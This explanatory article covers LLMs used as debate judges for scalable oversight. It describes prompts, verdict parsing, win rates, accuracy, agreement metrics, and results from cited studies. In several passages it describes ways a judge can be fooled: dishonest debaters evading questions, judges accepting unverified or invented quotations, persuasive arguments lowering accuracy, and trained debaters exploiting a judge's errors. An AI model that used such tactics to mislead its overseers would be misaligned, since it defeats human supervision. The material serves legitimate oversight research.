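# LLM judges of debates: deciding the winner from the transcript alone

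## What it means to judge a debate from its transcript

An LLM judge of debates is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads the transcript of a debate and names the winning side. Each debater argues for one side and may be a model or a person. AI safety researchers study these judges to find a way to supervise systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Others use the same set-up to find out which models argue well. In transcript-only judging, the judge decides from the written debate alone, without access to the debaters' sources, their hidden reasoning or outside tools such as a search engine.

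In an invented example, two models have read a lighthouse keeper's logbook and debate whether the light went dark on the night of 9 November because the keeper ran out of oil or because he put the lamp out deliberately. Debater A, arguing that the oil ran out, quotes the entry for 8 November, "drew the last of the oil from the tank", and concludes that the lamp had nothing to burn a day later. Debater B quotes the entry for the 9th, "light down at ten by my own hand", and calls it a confession. In its second turn, A replies that a keeper would also shut down a failing lamp by hand, so the entry fits either answer, and adds that a boat brought fresh oil on the 12th. B quotes the entry for the 9th again and insists that the words are plain.

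The judge sees the question, the two answers and those four speeches. It does not see the logbook, any notes the debaters made before speaking, or the ground truth (the answer known to be correct), which the experimenter uses to score the verdict. In this example, the logbook entry for 8 November continues "and filled forty cans for the winter", so the station had plenty of oil. B was defending the right answer but never quoted the line that proves it.

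In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave their debaters a science-fiction story, a private scratchpad and a tool that marks a quotation as verified if the words appear in the story. The judge saw only the arguments and was told to trust only verified quotations. This setup creates an information gap, because the debaters have read the story and the judge has not. Other experiments create a skill gap by showing everyone the same mathematics problem or piece of code and choosing a judge that is worse than the debaters at solving it.

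### What a debate has to beat

A verdict after a debate means little unless we know how the judge would have done without it. The simplest comparison is with the unaided judge, meaning the same judge answering the same question without reading any debate. In the lighthouse case, the unaided judge could only guess. On a general-knowledge question it might already do well, and a debate that leaves its score unchanged has added nothing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made a version of this comparison within a single session by asking each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate.

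The other usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer unopposed, though the judge can often ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its output. If the raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF rewards answers that merely sound true. Michael and colleagues therefore made the consultant argue for the wrong answer exactly half the time, which also gave the judge the same even odds as in a debate. They doubled the consultant's length limit so that the judge read as much argument per round as in a debate.

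That design makes consultancy rather easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and treat a clear win for debate over the unaided judge as stronger evidence in its favour. They also tested a version of consultancy in which the adviser argues for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how people use an AI system.

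### The 2018 proposal

Using debate this way goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018). They worried that people can train a system by judging its behaviour only while they can still tell good behaviour from bad, and they proposed a game as a remedy. Two agents receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

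Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question, to be tested in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind, without any survey of beaches, prices and weather. An agent that drops its line of argument for a new one loses, as Alice would if she switched to Hawaii. The full reason for the answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it. Both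 agents choose that path, and each has an incentive to make the points that hurt the other most.

Irving and colleagues made this precise by replacing the person with a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows polynomially with the length of the question q. Alone, H can answer problems in the complexity class P. If an advocate can give it a piece of evidence x to check, H can answer problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If an opponent can then give any reply y, the advocate wins only if there is some x that H accepts whatever the reply, or in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. If the number of turns also grows polynomially, debate with optimal play can answer any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which is believed to be far larger than NP.

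A debate over how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ shows how this works. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob identifies which one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about a hundred rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has to do only some addition and one test, whereas a direct count would require examining about 10³⁰ numbers. Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy, since it assumes perfect play and a judge that makes no mistakes.

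Their one experiment already used a machine as judge. An image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two agents who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing the pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. The honest agent won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% without that commitment. This matters for the theory because short debates work by narrowing the dispute, and a liar who can change the story midway can avoid that.

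### Checking one step, or reading the whole exchange

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the original protocol, describes a debate that moves to ever simpler factual disputes until it reaches one the judge can decide directly, so the judge does not have to weigh everything. In the lighthouse example, the dispute should narrow to whether any oil remained at the station on the 9th, which a single line of the logbook would settle.

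Getting people to debate like that proved hard. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions in free text. The dishonest debater ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections still stood. Often both sides just repeated their most compelling point. The researchers responded by changing the rules so that the debaters pick one disputed claim, the next round concerns only that claim, and whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the whole debate.

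In most later experiments, the judge decides from the whole transcript. The debaters in the study by Khan and colleagues speak for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words for the transcript, and the judge reads all of it before choosing. Khan and colleagues note that their debate was inspired by the 2018 game but works differently. Michael and colleagues explicitly recommend that the judge decide from the entire transcript. They also dropped the rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses, because an honest debater can misread a story, and they assigned the answers so that one debater always defends the truth and the other a falsehood.

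These choices are sensible for an experiment, but they mean the theoretical guarantee no longer applies. The PSPACE argument assumes optimal play and a judge who checks one small step. It doesn't cover a judge who reads two sides of free prose and forms an overall impression, especially when the argument is too tangled to check. Theorists still study the version in which the judge checks only a small part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge can decide a question correctly after inspecting very few bits of the transcript. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tries narrowing in practice by having models cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler claims that a weak judge can verify, and reports an average gain of 12.9% in judge accuracy.

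### Who argued better, and which answer is right

A debate coach would probably say that A won the lighthouse exchange, because A dealt with B's best evidence and brought a new fact while B repeated itself. But B's answer is correct. A verdict for A is therefore reasonable if the question is who debated better, but wrong if the question is which answer is correct, and the judge cannot tell from the transcript that these questions have different answers.

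A judge trying to find the truth can do a little better than score the speeches if it considers what a competent debater with the logbook would have said. If B is a strong debater, its silence about the oil suggests that there was none, but the silence is much weaker evidence if B often overlooks things. So the verdict depends partly on how capable the judge thinks the debaters are, as Michael and colleagues point out. In their human debates, 46% of the judges' errors came in debates where the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

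Studies give the judge different tasks. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), the judge only has to say which participant won, whereas Khan and colleagues tell the judge to pick the correct answer. These tasks need different tests. A motion such as "museums should be free" has no answer key, so the natural test is agreement, meaning how often the LLM judge gives the same verdict as people who read the same debate. For a factual question, the test is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth.

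High agreement does not imply high accuracy. Suppose people pick the right answer in 70 of 100 debates, and a model gives the same verdict as they do in 90. With two possible answers, the model's accuracy can be anywhere from 60%, if people were right in all 10 debates where it disagrees with them, to 80%, if they were wrong in all 10. Two judges who are each 70% accurate may agree in as few as 40 of 100 debates if they are never wrong about the same debate.

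Measuring a judge by its agreement with human verdicts also carries over any flaws in those verdicts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) observes that early work on LLM judges mostly validated them by correlation with human ratings, although researchers had often collected those ratings with vague instructions and inconsistent criteria. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when people answer without having a settled view, a model that matches their answers is matching noise.

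Ground truth can be less definite than the name suggests. In the reading-comprehension debates of Michael and colleagues, the "true" answer is the one the question's writer marked as correct. Some questions turned out to be ambiguous or mistaken, so judges of those questions were in effect guessing what the writer had in mind.

### What the verdicts are for

One use of these judgments is to rank debaters. The basic measure is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have each pair of debaters swap sides and average the two results. They then convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points predicts ten wins for every loss. This method needs no answer key, which makes it easy to apply, but it also means that the ranking measures how persuasive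 debaters are to that particular judge. Rankings can still be stable across judges. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) tested the same four debaters with seven different judges; six produced the same order, and the weakest could not tell the debaters apart. This is evidence that the judges share a standard, but not that the standard tracks truth.

A verdict can also serve as the answer to a question the judge could not settle alone, in which case it should be measured by its accuracy. Judges can become less accurate as the arguments they hear become more persuasive, as happened in the consultancy sessions of Khan and colleagues, although in the debates judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill.

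Finally, a verdict can be used as a reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sample the judge eight times on each exchange, so a model that wins six of the eight votes earns 0.75 and its opponent earns 0.25. Approving a wrong solution during training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

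### Why a model takes the judge's chair

The 2018 proposal made a person the judge, but it also suggested training models to predict human verdicts because human time was likely to run short. It described this as feasible because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, and it proposed checking the model by showing the same debates to it and to a person.

Studies with human judges have taken a lot of time. Michael and colleagues, working with 19 participants, needed nearly a year to get from first pilots to final results. The human part of the study by Khan and colleagues took over a thousand hours of annotators' time. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues replaced human judges with LLMs to save money and work faster, which let them cover nine tasks with about five million model calls. Carro and colleagues, who used both, collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000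 from models.

The assumptions behind replacing human judges with a model depend on the model's role. If the experiment is meant to predict how well people would judge, the model must respond to arguments roughly as people do and make similar mistakes. If the model will itself be the supervisor, as when an older system provides the reward for training a newer one, its resemblance to people matters less, but its verdicts must be accurate enough and remain so when debaters learn to exploit its errors.

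There is already reason to doubt that LLM judges resemble human ones. In a study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but LLM judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. One possible cause, suggested two years earlier by Kenton and colleagues, is that developers tune models largely to answer questions directly, which may do little to prepare them to weigh two opposed advocates.

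## How the judge is prompted and how its reply becomes a verdict

To use a language model as a judge, an experimenter joins the speeches into one document, labels the sides, writes out the question and prescribes a form for the reply. A short program then searches the model's reply for the verdict and converts it into a number. Researchers have made different choices at each step, and some of those choices shift a judge's score by several points.

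### Assembling the turns

In the debates of Khan and colleagues, the judge reads a transcript from which a program has removed the debaters' private notes. Both debaters write at the same time, so neither has seen the other's speech from the current round. To control length, Khan and colleagues ask for about 100 words, generate three candidates for every argument they need, and discard any candidate under 70 words or over 150. They shorten an overlong candidate only when too few survive.

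The program then checks whether a quotation exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks it as verified or unverified. It does not check quotations that the debater puts in ordinary quotation marks without the special ones.

This tests only a quotation's wording. In the lighthouse debate, A's quotation "drew the last of the oil from the tank" would pass, although the logbook entry goes on to mention forty full cans. A quotation with one word changed would fail even if it kept the original meaning.

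In 2024, Kenton and colleagues adopted this system for their tasks with a source text, but changed the word "quote" to "passage". They did this because debaters asked for quotes had looked for lines spoken by characters and found nothing to cite in articles that had none. They call their debaters Alice and Bob. Alice always defends the first answer and speaks first in the transcript, so the experimenters have to randomise which answer is listed first. Otherwise, the correct answer might always be in the same position.

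Elasky and colleagues (2026) use a proposer-and-critic format, so their judge gets the problem, the proposer's full answer, and then the speeches. The critic must commit to agreeing or disagreeing with the answer before the speeches begin, and neither participant may change position midway.

### Labelling the sides and stating the question

Each side needs a short label that the judge can repeat in its reply. Khan and colleagues use A and B, and Kenton and colleagues use 1 and 2. Labels and their order can sway a verdict, so Khan and colleagues have every transcript judged twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

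Liu, Liu and He give the judge the most basic instructions, in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*. They put the speaker's label on a line above each speech. Below the speeches, they ask the model to act as a debate evaluator, decide which participant won, and reply with only that participant's label. They give no guidance on truth, evidence, or how to treat unsupported claims.

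They also don't define winning for the judge. In preliminary tests, adding a definition made no significant difference, which they suggest may be because their definition matched the ordinary meaning of the word. They score the judge's verdicts against audience votes on debate.org, a debating website, about which side made the more convincing arguments. The judge and the audience are therefore asked roughly the same question, which is who argued better.

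A small change to the question can greatly reduce a judge's agreement with the audience. When Liu, Liu and He asked for the loser instead of the winner, GPT-3.5's agreement fell from 82.0% to 37.7%, while GPT-4's fell only from 84.5% to 80.9%. If GPT-3.5 had missed the change and kept naming winners, it would have scored about 18%, so it seems to have made that mistake in only some debates.

Khan and colleagues ask the judge for the correct answer. They tell it that it has not read the story, which makes the task hard, and explain the markers on quotations. The judge should trust only verified quotations and treat text in ordinary quotation marks as unverified. It should then consider each debater's strengths and weaknesses, reason step by step about which answer is likely to be right, and finish with a line that contains the letter of its chosen answer.

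Their instructions for the comparison conditions differ from the debate instructions in more than leaving out the debate. In consultancy, they warn the judge that the consultant may be arguing for the incorrect answer. They instead give the unaided judge the role of a "super-intelligent AI" and tell it to choose even when unsure. Comparing the debate judge with the unaided judge therefore varies the wording as well as the presence of a debate. The difference in wording is uncontrolled, though it probably matters little when the judge has no way of knowing the answer.

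Kenton and colleagues keep most of this wording in their prompts. For mathematics, logic and other tasks without a source text, they drop the lines about the unread article and the verified passages. The judge then has hardly any guidance on what to believe beyond an instruction to choose the correct answer "based on the evidence presented". All their judge prompts end with a reminder that the order of the answers is random and should not influence the choice.

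Elasky and colleagues ask the judge a narrower question, whether the proposer's answer is correct. A correct answer to a coding task meets the full specification and passes hidden tests. A correct answer to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, reproduces the output grid exactly. Because the critic may agree with the proposer, both can be right or both wrong, and the judge does not have to pick a winner.

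Elasky and colleagues' main prompt for the code tasks also contains four blocks of advice. The judge must work through an example before deciding and treat the proposer's defence of its own answer as biased. It must also have a concrete input on which the program fails before it marks the answer wrong, and it should lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues thus ask the judge to produce its own evidence, whereas Khan and colleagues steer it towards one kind of evidence.

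Judges given these instructions could reach different verdicts on the lighthouse transcript without any of them making a mistake. A judge asked for the winner could reasonably name A, who answered B's best evidence. A judge asked for the correct answer would have to weigh two verified quotations and guess what the logbook contains between them. If A were a proposer and B a critic, the judge could reject A's claim that the oil ran out without accepting that the keeper put out the lamp on purpose.

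### Checking that the judge obeys

Khan and colleagues found that their early judges ignored the instruction to distrust unverified quotations. They tested this by altering finished transcripts. In one version, they removed the verification markers. In others, they relabelled one debater's verified quotations as unverified, leaving the wording of the argument unchanged. A judge that uses the markers should become more accurate when the debater defending the wrong answer loses its verification, and less accurate when the debater defending the right answer does.

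With the first prompts, accuracy on 150 questions hardly changed. The judge accepted quotations whether or not the program had found them in the story, so a debater could have won with invented ones. Khan and colleagues then explained the quotation-checking system more explicitly and added advice on verification to the reasoning steps. After these changes, accuracy rose and fell as expected.

This is a better test of a prompt than overall accuracy, which can be high as long as the debaters happen to quote honestly. It also shows that the judge relies heavily on the markers. Accuracy dropped when the debater with the right answer lost its verification markers, even though its arguments had not changed, so a fault in the quotation checker would directly affect the verdicts.

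### Fixing the form of the reply and parsing it

The experimenter also decides whether the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu, Liu and He ask for only the label. Khan and colleagues ask for reasoning first (chain of thought), then the letter on a new line. Kenton and colleagues wrote two endings for their prompt, one asking for the answer alone and the other for an explanation followed by the answer, and used the first by default.

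Reasoning takes more computing time and makes the reply harder to parse. If a judge writes "A is stronger on the evidence, but the answer is B", a parser that takes the first capital letter will record the wrong side. The usual remedy is a final line in a fixed format. In their explain-first template, Liu, Liu and He require the last line to contain only the winning label, and they forbid ties.

Some replies still fail to parse, though Kenton and colleagues found invalid replies rare. Elasky and colleagues ask for the verdict in JSON, a structured data format. When they removed their four blocks of advice from the prompt, the share of debate verdicts that their program could read fell from over 99% to 87% for one judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The advice had apparently helped the model keep to the format, though that was not its purpose.

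The experimenter then has to decide how to count unreadable replies. Suppose a judge gives 87 readable verdicts in 100 replies, and 70 of them are right. Its accuracy is 80% if the unreadable replies are excluded and 70% if they count as errors. Excluding them can also distort a comparison, since the judge may break the format more often on long or confusing debates than on short ones.

Elasky and colleagues partly address this by comparing formats only on questions with valid results in every format, excluding fewer than 5% of questions from any dataset. They also tried a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-4B, but did not report its scores because it too often got stuck repeating itself.

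### From a reply to a number

The simplest verdict is a single label, which is enough to count wins but doesn't distinguish a narrow decision from an obvious one. Several methods can get a more detailed verdict from the same judge.

The prompt can also ask the judge for its confidence. In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges divided 100% between the two answers in steps of five percentage points, with a maximum of 95% on either answer. They could not choose 50%, so every response also showed which answer they favored. Carro and colleagues asked for confidence both before and after the debate, which can reveal a shift even when the judge keeps its answer. However, a language model's stated confidence is generated text, and a model that writes "80%" is not guaranteed to be right in 80% of such cases.

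Token probabilities avoid asking. A language model works by assigning a probability to every token, meaning every word or piece of a word, that could come next. If the prompt ends by asking which answer is more likely correct, the experimenter can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. With ℓ for the logarithm of each probability, the judge's probability for A, leaving all other tokens aside, is

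p(A) = exp(ℓ_A) / (exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B)).

Khan and colleagues use these log probabilities to choose among up to 32 drafts of a debater's next argument. They pair each draft with a dummy opponent that insists it is right, and keep the draft that leads the judge model to assign the highest probability to the debater's answer. In one printed pair of drafts, that probability is about 99.98% for one and 95% for the other. The judge would give the same letter for both, so the letter alone could not have ranked them.

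The method has two practical limits. First, it needs a provider that reveals the probabilities. Kenton and colleagues could not get them for their debater model, so they showed it four drafts and had it pick the most persuasive. Second, it works best when the model gives its letter before any reasoning. After writing a page of reasoning that favours A, the model will put nearly all its probability on "A", which mostly reflects what it has just written.

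Repeated sampling overcomes the second limit. The experimenter runs the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero (temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token) and counts the verdicts. Each debater's share of the verdicts can then serve as its reward, like the 0.75 and 0.25 that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues give for a six-to-two split among eight samples. A debater that improves a losing argument enough to win three votes instead of two gets a higher reward, even though it still loses the debate.

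Eight samples give a coarse estimate of the judge's probability of choosing the first side. If that probability is 0.75, the share in eight independent samples has a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15, so the same exchange could easily score 0.625 one time and 0.875 another. Using the majority verdict instead would remove most of this noise, but a six-to-two win would then receive the same reward as a unanimous one.

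A judge can also score criteria separately. Voters on debate.org say which side had the more convincing arguments, the better conduct, the more reliable sources, and the better spelling and grammar. An LLM judge can score each side on similar criteria, but somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose A gets 8 for argument and 5 for sources, and B gets 5 and 8. With equal weights they tie, and if sources count double, B wins. Separate scores make the judge's opinion easier to inspect, but the verdict then depends partly on weights that the judge did not choose.

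### Win rates and accuracy

To compare debaters, experimenters add up many verdicts. Khan and colleagues define the win rate of debater D₁ against debater D₂, before judge J, over N questions. Question qᵢ has two possible answers, aᵢ₁ and aᵢ₂, and D₁ defends the first:

ω₁(D₁, D₂, J) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{J(qᵢ, aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂) = aᵢ₁}.

The term in braces is 1 when the judge picks D₁'s answer and 0 otherwise. Khan and colleagues average D₁'s win rates before and after the debaters swap answers to get ω̄₁, and they call D₁ more persuasive than D₂ if ω̄₁ exceeds one half.

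Suppose D₁ wins 70 of 100 debates when it defends the first answers and 40 of 100 when it defends the second ones. Its averaged win rate is 55%. If the first answers were all correct, the judge picked the correct answer 70 times in the first set and 60 times in the second, so its accuracy was 65%. Both figures come from the same 200 verdicts, but only the accuracy requires an answer key. Khan and colleagues instead measure accuracy on debates between two copies of one model, so that neither side has the better debater.

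When debaters exchange answers, they have to produce new speeches, but when the experimenter exchanges labels, the judge rereads the same speeches with A and B reversed. An experiment can need both, because exchanging answers is fair to the debaters and exchanging labels cancels a judge's preference for a label or position. Two verdicts on the same question are not independent, so Kenton and colleagues average each such pair before they calculate margins of error.

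The formula includes the judge because a win rate means little unless the judge is named. Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same debates between a weak debater built on GPT-3.5-Turbo and a strong one built on GPT-4-Turbo. The weak debater won 18% of them with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 25% with Claude 2.1 and 30% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. All three judges favored the strong debater, but by quite different margins.

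Accuracy can be misleading when the judge has to approve or reject a single answer. If 80 of 100 proposed answers are right, a judge that approves everything is 80% accurate without separating right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for approvals and another for rejections. The F1 for approvals is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of approved answers that are right and the share of right answers that the judge approved. The F1 for rejections does the same with rejected answers and wrong answers. The judge that approves everything gets an F1 of 0.89 for approvals and 0 for rejections, so its macro-F1 is about 0.44.

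### Voting, examples and fine-tuning in the 2024 experiments

Most tests of ways to improve a judge without replacing it used models from 2023 and 2024, and the figures apply to those models. Khan and colleagues tried majority voting with GPT-4-Turbo, sampling several chain-of-thought verdicts at a temperature of 0.8. Three votes raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, which removed 19% of the errors, and adding more votes did not improve accuracy further.

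Those two figures imply that a single verdict was right about 79% of the time. If three such verdicts were independent, the majority would be right about 89% of the time, a gain of roughly ten points. The actual gain was less than half of that, presumably because samples from one model tend to make the same mistakes on the same debates. Voting can correct a judge's occasional errors, but not the errors it makes in most of its samples. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point.

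Worked examples in the prompt, known as few-shot prompting, helped GPT-4-Turbo somewhat more. Khan and colleagues placed human debates from the study by Michael and colleagues before the new transcript, each followed by the letter of the correct answer. Four examples raised accuracy by about 6 points. Beyond four, the benefit levelled off or reversed. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with examples than without. Khan and colleagues also tried choosing debates that human judges had got wrong, hoping the model would learn more from hard cases. This made no difference up to four examples and hurt GPT-4-Turbo after that.

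They also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo further (fine-tuned it) on 569 samples from the same human debates. The model became a better judge when it was trained to output only the correct letter, and it caught up with Claude 2.1, which had received no examples. Training it to imitate human judges' written reasoning made it worse. Khan and colleagues suspect that copying human deliberation kept the model from learning to deliberate effectively on its own. Another possibility is that 569 samples are too few to teach a way of reasoning, even if they are enough to teach a preference between two letters. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

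The human judges had asked questions during the debates and often remarked that they were leaning towards one answer. A model shown these remarks could have learned to copy that leaning instead of weighing the arguments, so Khan and colleagues removed the final question from the fine-tuning data and all the judge's messages from the few-shot examples.

Kenton and colleagues found that going from no examples to six produced no significant improvement overall across their tasks. Chain of thought made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. They suggest that a weak judge that writes its own reasoning relies on it and disregards the better reasoning in the speeches.

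These results conflict less than they seem to, because the judges and tasks differed. The 6-point gain came from one strong judge on one reading-comprehension task, and a weaker judge in the same experiment lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues used other judges, several of them weak, on varied tasks, including logic puzzles and questions about images. Examples probably help a judge that can already follow a debate and distract one that can't, though neither study set out to test this. Kenton and colleagues still had hopes for fine-tuning, and thought that a limited amount of practice in judging debates might make judges more accurate with a debate than without one.

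### A newer test of the prompt itself

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested the wording of the judge's prompt after noticing a strange failure on programming problems. The judge would accept a correct answer after the opening statements, when both proposer and critic supported it, and then reject it after the full debate. In these cases it tended to overrule them both with a counterexample of its own, often one containing an arithmetic error. The prompt's four blocks of advice, meant to make the judge careful, seemed to encourage this.

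So they deleted all four blocks and had the judges reread the same transcripts. The judges were two Qwen3.5 models of different sizes and gpt-oss-20B, which judged debates between copies of a larger model from its own family. The macro-F1 scores were as follows.

| Judge | Format | With the four blocks | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 0.833 | 0.847 |
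| Qwen3.5-122B | Consultancy | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Debate | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Consultancy | 0.777 | 0.753 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Debate | 0.787 | 0.732 |

The sceptical advice lowered the smaller Qwen judge's performance in consultancy but hardly affected it in debate. Debate's lead over consultancy was 14.0 points with the advice and 7.3 without it, so about half of debate's apparent benefit came from a prompt that handicapped consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat the lower figure as more robust. Removing the advice had little effect on the larger Qwen judge.

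The same deletion made gpt-oss-20B a worse judge, significantly so in debate, though some of that loss reflects the unreadable verdicts. No prompt was best for every judge. Anyone comparing debate with another method has to tune the prompt for both, because the wording can create or hide a difference between them. The stability of the larger Qwen judge suggests that the problem may shrink as judges improve, but this evidence comes from one model and one set of programming tasks.

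### Debates too long to judge in one pass

The methods described so far assume that the judge can take in the whole transcript at once. The debate.org debates that Liu, Liu and He used average about 1,600 words, which fits easily. They also tried the IQ2 dataset of 108 formal public debates, which average 17,579 words. Only 24 of these had a word count below GPT-3.5's limit of about 16,000 tokens. Removing the host and the audience would have reduced the average to 12,801 words, but left passages in which a debater answers a question that no longer appears.

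Current models accept much longer texts, so fitting the debate in has become less of a problem, but following it is still difficult. A judge that produces a verdict in one step has to track which claims the opponent answered, which ones a debater quietly dropped, and how good the evidence was on each side.

Debatrix, a judging system that Liang, Ye and colleagues published in 2024, divides the judging in two ways, one of which is by speech. The model reads each speech together with what it has kept from earlier ones, then writes an analysis and stores it for use with the next speech. By the end, it can judge from a running commentary that records rebuttals alongside the claims they were meant to answer.

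The other division is by dimension. The model separately assesses matters such as the arguments, the use of sources and the language, then combines these assessments into a verdict. In its commentary on the lighthouse debate, the model would note after A's second speech that A had offered an innocent explanation for the lamp going out "by my own hand", and after B's second speech that B had repeated the quotation without answering that explanation. Under sources, it would credit both sides for quoting the logbook.

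Liang, Ye and colleagues found that this matched the outcomes of real debates better than a single direct prompt did. But each analysis builds on the ones before it, so if the model misreads the second speech, the mistake goes into the notes and the model may treat it as settled in every later step. The procedure also directs all of the judge's attention to what the debaters said and how well they answered each other. That suits the question of who argued better, but in the lighthouse debate it would make the judge more likely to choose A, and its notes would still not mention the forty cans of oil.

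## Agreement with human judges when no answer is correct

When a debate motion has no correct answer, the only record of who won is what people decided. People also disagree about who won, so a figure such as "86% agreement with humans" is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another on the same debates and how much agreement chance alone would produce.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), a study of LLM judges on questions without a consensus, points out that the high agreement rates people cite in favour of such judges come from tasks like mathematics, writing and coding. Agreement on policy and opinion debates therefore has to be measured separately.

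### Raw agreement, kappa and tau

Raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match, is easy to understand, but it includes matches that occur by chance. If two judges both tend to favour the Pro side, which supports the motion, they will often agree even if neither reads the transcript.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge picks each side. Then

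κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two judges each pick Pro in 60% of debates and Con in 40%, and agree with each other in 80%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pick Pro in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of debates and both Con in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would agree by chance in 52%. Kappa is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

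Two judges can agree in 80% of debates and still do no better than chance. If both pick Pro in 90% of debates, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. When judges give marks on a scale instead of naming a winner, researchers use a weighted kappa, which treats marks of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than marks of 1 and 5.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two judges' rankings agree. If C is the number of pairs of items that the judges put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then τ = (C − D) / (C + D). It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Two judges who rank four debaters and disagree only about the order of the top two agree on five of the six pairs, so their tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Variants of tau deal with ties.

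Kappa and tau can differ widely for the same judge, because tau depends only on the order of the marks. A judge who gives every speech one mark less than everyone else has a perfect tau but a poor kappa. Ordinary correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference like this. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 LLM judges on material other than debates, found that 36 correlated strongly with human ratings but only 27 also reached a human level of kappa.

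### Predicting the audience on debate.org

The best-known figures come from debate.org, which has since closed. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He used debates of three to five rounds without forfeits, and counted a side as the winner if it led the audience vote by more than two votes. They sampled 1,500 debates in the original proportions, with Con winning about 60%. Two of the researchers also judged 75 debates without seeing each other's answers.

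| Judge | Debates | Agreement with the audience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,500 | 86.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1,500 | 82.0% |
| Best earlier system (a fine-tuned BERT model) | 1,964 | 80.0% |
| Second human annotator | 75 | 78.7% |
| First human annotator | 75 | 77.3% |
| Rule: the side that speaks last wins | 6,058 | 67.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 1,500 | 65.7% |

BERT is an older and much smaller language model, but it was trained specifically for this task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat it without such training, which is impressive. LLaMA2-70B did slightly worse than a rule that doesn't require reading the debate.

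The speaks-last rule scores 67.5%, which makes it a more demanding baseline than a coin toss, and GPT-4 beats it by about 19 points. If GPT-4 picked Con about as often as the audience did, chance agreement would again be 52% and its kappa would be about 0.71, compared with about 0.54 for the human annotators. Some of the agreement may also come from a shared preference for the side that speaks last, since Liu, Liu and He found that both models tend to favour it.

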